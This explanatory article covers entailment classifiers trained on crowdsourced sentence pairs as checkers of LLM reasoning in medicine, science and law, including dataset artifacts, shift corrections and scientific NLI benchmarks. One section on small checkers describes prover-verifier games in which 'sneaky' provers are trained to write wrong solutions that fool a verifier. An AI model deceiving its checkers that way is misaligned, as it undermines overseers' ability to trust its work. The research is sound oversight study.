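# Entailment classifiers trained on crowdsourced sentence pairs as checkers of machine-written scientific, clinical and legal reasoning

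## What does an entailment classifier do when it checks a reasoning step?

An entailment classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether one piece of text follows from another. Researchers developed these models mainly to test language understanding, and trained most of them on short English sentence pairs that paid non-experts wrote to order. Developers now also use them to check the chains of reasoning that large language models write about drug trials, laboratory findings and contracts, because a classifier looks like a cheap way to check each step. The difficulty is that the workers wrote about photographs, travel and telephone calls, while the chains are about medicine, science and law.

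The task is called natural-language inference (NLI). Each example pairs a premise, which is assumed true, with a hypothesis, and the classifier chooses one of three labels for the pair. *Entailment* means the hypothesis is true if the premise is, *contradiction* means it is false if the premise is true, and *neutral* means the premise doesn't settle it. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) points out that these relations depend on knowledge of the world as well as the meanings of words. For example, inferring "Some men are playing a sport" from "A soccer game with multiple males playing" requires knowing what soccer is.

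A neutral hypothesis may well be true. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is neutral with respect to a sentence about soccer. The classifier therefore estimates how far a given premise supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is correct.

### How the training pairs came about

The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) was the first large set of examples. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 pairs from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions allowed workers to use the caption and "what you know about the world". The new captions became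 the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples for that premise, so the three classes were equal in size. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label without knowing the original one. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

Every SNLI pair describes a single scene in an imaginary photograph, so workers could nearly always assume that a dog mentioned in both sentences was the same dog. Without this assumption, the labels would be unreliable. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same event.

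Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same method in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to build MultiNLI, which has about 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including government documents, fiction, travel guides, telephone conversations and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Workers again wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The corpus covers much more than photo captions, but it is limited for checking technical arguments because Williams and her co-authors avoided genres too difficult for untrained annotators and removed mathematical formulae, bibliographic references and lists by hand.

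Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The *matched* test set draws on those five, and the *mismatched* set draws on the other five. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), a competition built on the corpus, explains that the mismatched set tests models on text from sources absent from training. It was an easy test of generalisation. After training on MultiNLI, ESIM, one of the strongest NLI models of the time, scored 72.3% on matched pairs and 72.1% on mismatched pairs. It scored 60.7% on SNLI, 26 points below the 86.7% it reached when trained on SNLI itself. Mismatched pairs still have hypotheses written by the same pool of workers under much the same instructions, so a good mismatched score is weak evidence of how a classifier will do on a radiology report.

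### From a reasoning step to a pair

Suppose a language model interpreting a blood test has written "The patient's potassium is 6.1 mmol/L" and "The laboratory's normal range is 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L". Its next step is "The patient's potassium is above the normal range". To check that step, one joins the earlier statements into a single premise and uses the new step as the hypothesis.

The classifier turns the pair into three raw scores, called logits, one for each label. Let them be 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction (the example and its numbers are invented). The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total:

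- entailment: 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.94
- neutral: 2.7 / 58.3 ≈ 0.05
- contradiction: 1 / 58.3 ≈ 0.02

(Rounding pushes the sum slightly over 1.) Only the gaps between the logits matter, so 14, 11 and 10 would give the same result. A step passes if its entailment probability is above a chosen threshold, so this step would pass at a threshold of 0.9 but fail at 0.95. Accepting a step whenever entailment is the most probable label is a laxer rule, because logits of 1, 0.8 and 0.7 would pass with an entailment probability of just 0.39. The softmax doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 94 in 100 steps scored at 0.94 are sound.

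The model might then write, "The patient should stop taking spironolactone." Spironolactone can raise potassium, but neither earlier statement mentions the drug, so the right label is neutral and the step fails, though a doctor who has read the chart might agree with it. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a benchmark for verifiers, distinguishes steps that need support from outside knowledge, steps that must follow from earlier steps, and steps that need both. A classifier whose only premise is the earlier steps can test whether a step follows from them. To test the outside knowledge, someone has to find the evidence and add it to the premise.

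Existing systems differ in what they count as the premise and in which probability they use. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) breaks each step into smaller claims, treats the last as a conclusion and the rest as its premises (the order flips after "because" or "since"), and takes the entailment probability from a ready-made NLI model. A neutral conclusion deliberately gets a low score, since the language model may have made it up. A separate score checks for contradictions with the problem text and earlier conclusions. The NLI metrics in *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) use only the contradiction probability.

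This choice matters because invented claims often contradict nothing, so a checker that accepts any step that isn't contradicted will miss many of them. Prasad and colleagues used a program to insert errors into expert-written reasoning chains and measured how well each score tracked them, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect. For steps with an added negation, the contradiction scores from Golovneva and colleagues reached 0.82 and the ReCEval correctness scores reached 0.88. For invented content, the figures were 0.20 and 0.89. The ReCEval figures are the best of several scores, one of which does not use an NLI model, so the entailment probability may not account for all of the improvement.

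A checker needs a way to combine step scores into a verdict on the whole chain, and it usually takes the lowest. The proof generator in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) scores each conclusion as the minimum of its own step's validity and the scores of its premises. Prasad and colleagues also take the minimum. *Entailer* (2022), a question-answering system, also builds proofs as trees of entailments, each with several premises. It computes a proof score for each conclusion from the statements beneath it in the tree and returns the answer whose proof scores highest. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks steps with formal logic solvers instead of a classifier, but it too lets later steps use each conclusion that passes as a premise. A single false conclusion that passes can then make later conclusions wrong, even if they follow validly from it.

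### Why the checker should be small

Entailment classifiers are used partly because they take little compute. A classifier runs once per step and returns three numbers, so it is practical to check every step. A more general argument concerns models whose work is too difficult for their supervisors, human or machine, to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes the problem as ensuring that less capable systems, including humans, can validate what a strong model produces.

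The best-known experiment here is by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct, alongside "helpful" provers that wrote correct solutions the verifier would accept and "sneaky" provers that wrote wrong solutions to fool it. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So reasoning that a small model can check seems to be easier for people in a hurry to check too. The 2026 work on the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is also trained to be checkable, uses a solver trained only for correctness and a translator that rewrites its solution into checkable form.

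These results support the aim of having small checkers more than they support entailment classifiers in particular. The verifiers in the games trained against the provers they had to judge, including deceptive ones, and an off-the-shelf NLI model has not been trained this way.

A separate checker can also help when cost is not a concern. Yang and colleagues note that a generator that is given the sentence it has to prove tends to invent steps that lead to it. Their verifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, judges each step without reference to that sentence. Without the verifier, their system did worse on expert-written proofs and failed completely on a set of simple synthetic ones. However, they trained the verifier on the same kind of proof steps it later judged.

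### Counting the checker's mistakes

Take 100 reasoning steps, again invented, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty:

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Faulty steps | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The acceptance rate on valid steps, or true positive rate (TPR), is 72/80 = 0.90. The rejection rate on invalid steps, or true negative rate (TNR), is 8/20 = 0.40. Overall accuracy is 80%, which sounds respectable until one notices that a checker accepting every step would also get 80%. For this reason benchmarks of mathematical verifiers such as *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

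balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR) = 2 × 0.90 × 0.40 / 1.30 ≈ 0.55

The checker that accepts everything has a TNR of zero and so a balanced F1 of zero. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two rates, would be 0.65 for our classifier and 0.50 for the checker that accepts everything. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports both measures and notes that balanced F1 penalises lopsided performance. It also warns that another benchmark, ProcessBench, calls balanced F1 simply "F1 score", a name that ordinarily means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

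Macro F1, which some studies of NLI report instead of accuracy, is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for each class. For the sound steps in the table, precision is 72/84 and recall is 72/80, so F1 is 0.88. For the faulty steps, precision is 8/16 and recall is 8/20, so F1 is 0.44. The macro F1 is 0.66. With the three NLI labels, the average covers three classes.

TPR and TNR do not depend on how many of the steps are faulty, but the share of accepted steps that are faulty does. In the table, 12 of the 84 accepted steps are faulty, or 14%. If there were 80 faulty steps instead of 20 and the two rates stayed the same, 48 of 120 accepted steps would be faulty, or 40%. Wrong rejections also add up over a chain. If a checker accepts each sound step with probability 0.90, independently of the others, it will accept every step of a sound ten-step chain only about 35% of the time. Lowering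 the threshold raises that figure but also lets more faulty steps through.

### What a classifier can score without the premise

High accuracy on SNLI or MultiNLI does not by itself show that a classifier compares the hypothesis with the premise. The standard check is the premise-blind baseline (also called the hypothesis-only baseline), a classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy measures how well a classifier can score without making the comparison. If the labels depended on both sentences, its accuracy should be near chance.

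It was nowhere near chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple text classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. They then divided each test set into the pairs that this classifier got right, which they called easy, and the hard remainder, and tested strong NLI models on each part. DIIN was the best of these:

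| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Premise-blind classifier | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| DIIN, all pairs | 86.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| DIIN, hard pairs only | 72.7 | 64.1 | 64.4 |

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got almost the same figures with a neural model, 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They tested ten NLI datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote specifically for the dataset.

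The clues come from the habits of workers who had to write many sentences quickly. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation, so "nobody" and "no" are signs of contradiction. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged this, since the worked example in SNLI turns two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

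It is harder to tell how far a given classifier relies on such clues. The premise-blind score measures the clues available in the data, and a model that sees both sentences may use fewer of them. Some of DIIN's loss on the hard pairs is also unavoidable, because that subset collects the cases where surface clues point to the wrong label. A few of the clues are legitimate, since a sentence about a dog can entail one about an animal. Still, losses of 14 points on SNLI and 12 to 13 on MultiNLI are large, and relying on these clues would be a flaw in a step verifier. For example, "The patient has no known allergies" contains a negation but may follow word for word from the record. The same baseline can be applied to reasoning steps by training a verifier on the new step alone and measuring how much of its accuracy remains.

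## How do machine-written technical steps differ from the sentence pairs the classifiers were trained on?

Five things change at once when a classifier trained on SNLI or MultiNLI checks a language model's clinical or legal argument. The text looks different, the argument relies on specialist knowledge, "entails" may mean something else, a model wrote the sentence, and the proportion of good to bad steps is different. Any of these changes can reduce accuracy. Unlabelled text from the new domain is enough to correct some of the resulting errors but doesn't help with the rest, so it matters which change is causing them.

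### Words, numbers and length

SNLI's sentences are short. Bowman and colleagues report that premises average 14.1 tokens (roughly words) and hypotheses 8.3, and that the whole corpus uses about 37,000 distinct words. Williams and colleagues noted that references to time, belief and modality (words like "should") are so rare in SNLI that they hardly affect a model's score. MultiNLI has more such references and longer premises, which average 22.3 words. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) observe that there are no science texts in SNLI, MultiNLI or ANLI, a harder training set that came later.

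A classifier can miss the link between premise and hypothesis when it doesn't know a word. If a note records "no CP" and the next step is "The patient has no chest pain", a classifier that can't connect the two will probably choose neutral. Numbers can also mislead it. If the premise gives a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL and the step gives the same concentration as 106 µmol/L, a classifier that compares the figures as printed will treat them as conflicting. Conversely, "0.5 mg" and "5 mg" look almost alike but differ tenfold. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, introduced MedNLI, a set of clinical pairs with hypotheses written by doctors, and found that inferences from laboratory values were very hard for models that hadn't seen the same value many times.

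MedNLI premises, which come from clinical notes, average 20 tokens, about the same as MultiNLI's, so length is less of a problem for clinical notes. Length becomes a problem when the premise is everything the model has written so far. If each step is 20 words long, the premise for the tenth step is 180 words, eight times the MultiNLI average. The crowdsourced premises are also single sentences, so the classifiers were not trained to combine statements several sentences apart.

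*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker built around testing each step against sets of earlier steps, because a conclusion often needs several of them jointly. Kohli and colleagues use large language models to label these relations because they judge existing NLI models not yet reliable on long, specialised, multi-premise reasoning. Their main results don't include a dedicated NLI model for comparison, so their judgement is informed but untested there.

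### Knowledge the premise leaves out

In one MedNLI pair, the premise reports that ALT, AST and lactate were elevated, and the hypothesis is "patient has abnormal lfts". Doctors labeled the pair as entailment. ALT and AST are liver enzymes and "lfts" are liver function tests, so a clinician sees the inference immediately. Someone without that knowledge couldn't tell whether the hypothesis follows, and could reasonably answer neutral.

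The MedNLI doctors had nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers, except that they could draw on medicine as well as common sense. The main difference is who read the sentences, so the MedNLI labels in effect record what a physician would infer rather than what a member of the public would, as in SNLI.

Romanov and Shivade also estimated how far apart the ideas in a pair are by counting the links between concepts in the premise and those in the hypothesis. For MedNLI they used SNOMED CT, a medical terminology arranged as a network, and very few pairs had directly linked concepts. For SNLI, the distances were close to one link on WordNet, a general network of word meanings. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in how finely they divide concepts, but it fits the idea that medical inferences pass through more intermediate facts.

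A classifier without the relevant background knowledge will reject sound steps. One that has learned some of it can make the opposite mistake and accept a step that leaves out a fact the argument needed to state. An invented example is the step from "A sixteen-year-old signed the contract" to "The contract can be set aside". In many jurisdictions a lawyer would accept this step, subject to exceptions for things like food and lodging. But the conclusion depends on which law applies, and the premise doesn't mention that.

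### Three meanings of "entails"

Suppose the premise is "The patient has a temperature of 39.2 °C and is coughing up rust-coloured sputum". The right label for a hypothesis depends on how much a reader may add:

| Hypothesis | Strict deduction from the words | What a competent reader would infer | Plausible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is coughing. | entailed | entailed | supported |
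| The patient has a fever. | neutral | entailed | supported |
| The patient has pneumonia. | neutral | neutral | supported |

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) studies the middle standard. It keeps the usual definition of entailment but divides entailments into two kinds. An *explicit* entailment follows from the meanings of the words and the grammar. An *implied* entailment takes a further mental step, which may use logic, world knowledge, conversational conventions or figurative language. If Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie says she is too tired, the explicit entailment is that Sophie claims to be tired, and the implied one is that she would rather not go.

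Havaldar and her co-authors estimated how much of this the standard corpora contain by training a large text model, T5-XXL, to tell the two kinds apart and running it on the entailed pairs in four test sets. Two annotators checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 92% of them. The researchers then trained a separate copy of T5-XXL on each corpus and tested each one on INLI, their own dataset of 40,000 pairs, which a language model wrote from existing collections of indirect answers and social norms.

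| Corpus | Share of its entailments that are implied (%) | Accuracy on implied entailments after training on it (%) | Accuracy on explicit entailments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3 | 50.0 | 94.3 |
| MultiNLI | 3.7 | 52.8 | 96.5 |
| WANLI | 5.5 | 52.5 | 90.5 |
| ANLI | 15.7 | 71.4 | 98.3 |

WANLI is a corpus that crowdworkers and a language model produced together. Every hypothesis in those two accuracy columns is a true entailment, so the scores near 50% are the share of valid pairs that the classifiers accepted. Havaldar and colleagues interpret these scores as guessing, but a classifier guessing evenly among three labels would score 33%. The classifiers may instead be applying the narrow standard they learned in training. Either way, a step verifier built on them would reject about half of the sound steps that require the reader to make an inference.

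It is unclear how far the figure applies to technical text. INLI covers everyday subjects such as parties, neighbours and table manners, and Havaldar and colleagues warn that it may generalise poorly to medical or legal writing. Even within the dataset, a model trained on the conversational half scored 96.5% on that half but 69.5% on the half about social situations.

Kohli and colleagues also use the word "implied", but their standard is looser than Havaldar's. Their checker has four labels, entailment, implied, neutral and contradiction, and they reserve "implied" for *abductive* support, meaning support for a plausible explanation of the facts. They argue that most open-ended reasoning in medicine, law and science relies on this kind of support and that three-label NLI often labels it neutral. The pneumonia example in the table would be implied under Kohli's standard and neutral under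 Havaldar's. As a precaution, Kohli and colleagues count an implied relation only if the supporting statement is near the step in the text.

Careful instructions don't remove the ambiguity. Before collecting MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade had two radiologists label the same pairs, and most of the disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". In these cases, one radiologist was thinking of what is generally true and the other of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant.

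### How a wrong sentence comes to be written

One SNLI premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and the worker asked to write a false statement about it wrote "The man is sleeping". Gururangan and colleagues found that "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, is among the most typical words in SNLI contradictions. "Cat" is too, probably because many of the photographs described in the premises showed dogs.

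A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Technical steps are often longer than 12 tokens, so a classifier that has learned this pattern will tend to label them neutral regardless of their content.

Experts also leave traces of the label in the sentences they write. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that doctors wrote entailments by making specific terms generic, and contradictions by negating the premise or asserting that the patient was in good health. Language models leave traces too. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, a 2024 study of pairs written by three models, classifiers that saw only the hypothesis predicted the label well. Those trained on one model's sentences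 did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns that human-written ones lack. People and models both seem to leave these traces because they are asked to write a sentence with a given label.

A model produces faulty reasoning steps without being asked to, and writes them with the same vocabulary and confidence as sound ones. In one of Kohli's cases, from paediatric urology, the model correctly noted a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum), a narrowed urethral opening and no sign of an emergency. It then recommended reassurance and no further imaging, which the physician marked as misdirected. Physicians labelling these chains could choose "partially true" or "hedging" as well as correct or incorrect. A crowdworker told to write a false sentence seems unlikely to produce one that is partially true or hedged.

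This kind of error is hard to catch for a classifier that has learned to treat shared words as evidence of entailment. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. If the classes are equally common, a hypothesis of this type is an entailment about 96% of the time. A faulty step that rearranges the facts of the case can also contain only words from its premise. The strong language models that Kohli and colleagues used as judges also accepted most of the faulty clinical steps.

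Machine-written technical steps usually differ from the training pairs in both author and subject matter, but either can change without the other. A model's reasoning about a photograph would use SNLI's vocabulary but contain a model's mistakes, and a doctor's note has a human author but unfamiliar vocabulary. An experiment that tests a MultiNLI-trained classifier only on model-written clinical steps changes both, so it cannot show which one caused a drop in accuracy.

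### Covariate, concept and label shift

Statisticians sort such changes by which probabilities move. Let *x* be a premise-hypothesis pair and *y* its correct label, and let P_train and P_use be the probabilities in the training data and in use. One can split the joint probability in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

- Covariate shift: P_use(x) ≠ P_train(x), while P_use(y | x) = P_train(y | x). The inputs change and the right label for any given input stays the same.
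- Concept shift: P_use(y | x) ≠ P_train(y | x). The right label for the same input changes.
- Label shift: P_use(y) ≠ P_train(y), while P_use(x | y) = P_train(x | y). The class proportions change and each class looks as it did before.

Label shift has several names, including prior probability shift (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023). Covariate shift and label shift are fairly easy to treat mathematically because each holds one conditional probability fixed (*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, 2022). Concept shift in general does not hold one fixed.

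| Difference | Kind of shift | Can one repair it without new labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Words, numbers, length | Covariate | In part |
| Unstated background | Concept, since the reference reader changes | Only by adding the missing facts to the premise |
| Meaning of "entails" | Concept | No |
| Machine authorship | Covariate | In part, and it breaks the label-shift assumption |
| Proportions of valid and invalid steps | Label | Yes, if nothing else has changed |

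The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training example by P_use(x) / P_train(x), so that examples resembling the new domain count for more. Unlabelled text is enough to estimate these weights, but the two domains have to overlap. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that they may not. For example, no weighting of photo captions will produce a pair about liver enzymes. Unlabelled text can still teach a model vocabulary. Romanov and Shivade gained up to 3.1 points on MedNLI by refining a model's word representations on clinical notes, though they also trained that model on the doctors' labels.

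Concept shift is harder because, in the words of *Shift Happens* (2021), the relationship between input and label "has changed in an unknown way". No number of unlabelled clinical steps would show whether a hypothesis like "The patient has pneumonia" should pass. Someone has to decide that and label training examples accordingly. Such labels seem to work. When Havaldar and colleagues took a T5-XXL model already trained on standard NLI data and trained it further on INLI, with both kinds of entailment under one label, its accuracy on INLI rose from 77.8% to 90.9%. Its accuracy fell by about one point on SNLI and hardly at all on MultiNLI.

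An easier fix for unstated background is to add the missing fact to the premise. If someone adds "ALT and AST are liver enzymes, and high levels count as abnormal liver function tests", the liver pair becomes an entailment even under strict deduction. This replaces the concept shift with a longer premise, but it requires knowing which fact is missing.

The change in authorship is harder to classify. If *x* is the whole pair, the right label doesn't depend on who wrote the hypothesis, so only the inputs have changed. But a classifier that relies on clues responds to only a small part of the pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no". In SNLI that clue points to contradiction, while in a clinical argument "no fever" may simply restate the record. The relation between the clue and the label has therefore changed, even though the right label for any given pair hasn't.

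### The label-shift case, worked through

A third of the crowdsourced pairs are entailments by design. The share of machine-written steps that are invalid depends on the model writing them and on how strict the standard is, and it is not necessarily small. The rates Kohli and colleagues report imply that about 145 of their 305 clinical steps were bad, but a small model wrote them, and partially true and hedged steps counted as bad.

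Take a verifier that accepts 90% of valid steps and 30% of invalid ones, and let *π* be the share of steps that are invalid. The share of accepted steps that are bad is then

0.30π / (0.30π + 0.90(1 − π))

For every 1,000 steps this gives:

| | 5% of steps invalid | 40% of steps invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps accepted | 855 | 540 |
| Invalid steps accepted | 15 | 120 |
| Share of accepted steps that are bad | 1.7% | 18.2% |
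| Valid steps rejected | 95 | 60 |
| Invalid steps rejected | 35 | 280 |
| Share of rejected steps that are valid | 73.1% | 17.6% |

Both columns describe the same verifier. When few steps are invalid, its approvals are dependable, but most of the steps it flags are valid. When many steps are invalid, most of its flags are correct, but nearly one in five of its approvals is wrong.

The scores need adjusting too. González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot, in general, be calibrated for two samples with different class proportions. If the new proportions are known, the correction is to multiply each label's probability by P_use(y) / P_train(y) and rescale so that they sum to 1. Suppose a classifier trained on equal thirds, and well calibrated there, gives entailment a probability of 0.70. If 5% of steps are invalid, the corrected figure is

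(0.70 × 0.95/0.333) / (0.70 × 0.95/0.333 + 0.30 × 0.05/0.667) ≈ 0.99

If 40% of the steps are invalid, the corrected score is about 0.88. Both figures assume that neutral and contradiction remain equally common. The raw score was too low in both cases because two thirds of the training pairs were not entailments.

Usually nobody knows the new proportions, but Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate them from unlabelled data. In this example, the overall acceptance rate *r* must equal 0.90(1 − π) + 0.30π, so

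π = (0.90 − r) / 0.60

If the verifier accepts 87% of a new batch, then 5% of the steps are invalid, and if it accepts 66%, then 40% are. With more than two classes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each class. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) gives the estimate as the inverse of that matrix times the observed label frequencies. The method works with an inaccurate classifier as long as the classifier separates the classes. In this example, an error of 3 points in the acceptance rate *r* becomes an error of 5 points in the invalid share *π*, and the error would grow without limit as the acceptance rates for valid and invalid steps approached each other.

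All of this assumes that the 90% and 30% still hold in the new domain. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with cases where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Crowdsourcing worked in this order, since workers started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. A language model writes the step first and its validity is judged afterwards, so there is little reason to expect invalid steps to resemble the non-entailed sentences in SNLI.

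The estimate can be badly wrong when the assumption fails. Suppose that 5% of the steps are invalid, as before, but that unfamiliar abbreviations have cut the acceptance rate on valid steps from 90% to 75%. The verifier now accepts 72.75% of all steps, and the formula gives (0.90 − 0.7275) / 0.60, or about 29% invalid. The extra rejections are the verifier's errors, but the formula attributes them to the model writing the steps.

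The mistake may not be detectable from the unlabelled batch. An acceptance rate above 90% or below 30% would show that something was wrong, because *π* would be greater than 1 or negative, but 72.75% looks ordinary. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. González and colleagues tested methods for estimating class proportions under several kinds of shift, and none was robust to all of them.

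The solution is to measure the acceptance rates for valid and invalid steps again on labelled examples from the new domain. With 100 steps of each kind, the margins of error would be about 6 percentage points for a rate of 90% and 9 for a rate of 30%. Labelling 200 steps is a small job compared with labelling SNLI, though in medicine or law the labellers have to be experts.

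## How well do these classifiers work on scientific text?

Entailment classifiers lose accuracy even when they move from one general corpus to another, so a drop on scientific text is hard to interpret without knowing the size of that ordinary drop. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) measured the ordinary drop in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*. They trained six strong models of the time on SNLI, on MultiNLI or on both, and tested each one on corpora it had not been trained on, including SICK, a set of 9,840 pairs generated automatically from photo captions and video descriptions. Accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points across all the experiments.

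The model that lost least was BERT, which its developers pre-trained on books and Wikipedia and which researchers then fine-tune for a particular task. Its accuracy in percent was:

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
| Both | 90.6 | not tested | 59.1 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare each classifier's score on a new corpus with its score on the corpus it was trained on. By that measure, BERT lost 14.9 points going from SNLI to MultiNLI, 29.0 from MultiNLI to SICK, and only 3.6 from MultiNLI to SNLI. The 3.6 understates the loss from transfer, because a BERT trained on SNLI scored 10 points higher on SNLI than the one trained on MultiNLI. Unless stated otherwise, the losses below compare two classifiers on the same test set, which is the comparison needed to choose between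 direct transfer and new training data.

Even among everyday sentences, classifiers do not always score well on text that resembles their training data. SICK's sentences describe photographs, as SNLI's do, yet classifiers trained on SNLI did worse on SICK than on MultiNLI's fiction and government documents. Pre-training helped BERT a great deal between SNLI and MultiNLI but hardly helped on SICK. Unlike SICK, SNLI and MultiNLI share a method of collecting pairs and nearly the same instructions to workers. After looking at a small sample of errors, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggested that SICK has a narrower, more strictly logical notion of contradiction.

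### Four sets of scientific pairs

SciTail, from 2018, is the oldest of the scientific datasets. It has two labels, entailment and no entailment. Sadat and Caragea (2022) point out in *SCINLI* that it comes from school-level science questions and answers and so reads nothing like a research paper.

To cover research writing, they built SciNLI from papers on computational linguistics, and they did it without asking anyone to write sentences. A program searches the papers for sentences that open with a linking phrase such as "Therefore" or "However", pairs each one with the sentence before it, and takes the label from the phrase. It then deletes the phrase, since a classifier could otherwise read the answer off the first word. There are four labels:

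| Label | Typical deleted phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Specifically", "In particular", "That is" | One sentence generalises, specifies or restates the other |
| Reasoning | "Therefore", "Thus", "As a result" | The first sentence gives the reason, cause or condition for the second |
| Contrasting | "However", "In contrast" | One sentence compares, criticises or limits the other |
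| Neutral | none | The sentences are independent |

For the neutral class, the program joins sentences from separate places in the same paper.

These labels are only as reliable as the papers' use of linking phrases such as "thus", so three annotators labelled the development and test pairs by hand, seeing only the two sentences. Sadat and Caragea kept a pair only when the majority label matched the linking phrase, which happened for 6,904 of 8,044 pairs. Agreement was lowest for reasoning, at 74.6%, so for about a quarter of the "therefore" pairs the annotators did not see a reason and a result in the two sentences alone. Discarding the mismatched pairs makes the test labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier, because the discarded pairs include the ones that people found unclear.

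Sadat and Caragea (2024), in *MSCINLI*, applied the same method to five areas of computer science: hardware, networks, software engineering, security and privacy, and machine learning (papers from the NeurIPS conference). Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, then collected pairs from psychology, engineering and public health, with separate expert annotators for each field. Their dataset, MisMatched, has no training pairs because it is meant to test classifiers trained on the computer-science sets.

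| | Training pairs | Development and test pairs | Average words per sentence | Hypothesis words also in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 23,596 | 3,430 | 11 and 10 | 55% |
| SciNLI | 101,412 | 6,000 | 27 and 26 | 30% |
| MSciNLI | 127,320 | 5,000 | 27 and 26 | 30% |
| MisMatched | none | 2,700 | 27 and 26 | 31% |

Nobody checked the automatic labels in the SciNLI and MSciNLI training sets, but labeling errors seem to do little harm. Sadat and Caragea removed the quarter of MSciNLI's training pairs that were hardest for a classifier to learn, where wrong labels should be most common, and the score barely changed (76.6 macro F1 against 77.2).

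### Training on one dataset and testing on another

The most useful table in the MSciNLI paper comes from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with a better pre-training procedure. Sadat and Caragea fine-tuned one copy on each of four datasets and tested every copy on all four. Because the labels differ, they merged everything except entailment into a single class, "not entailment". The scores are macro F1 in percent:

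| Trained on | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SciTail | Tested on SciNLI | Tested on MSciNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 91.31 | 78.18 | 45.40 | 47.57 |
| SciTail | 73.42 | 91.19 | 48.64 | 48.86 |
| SciNLI | 53.63 | 51.62 | 86.03 | 81.43 |
| MSciNLI | 58.72 | 55.66 | 83.18 | 82.56 |

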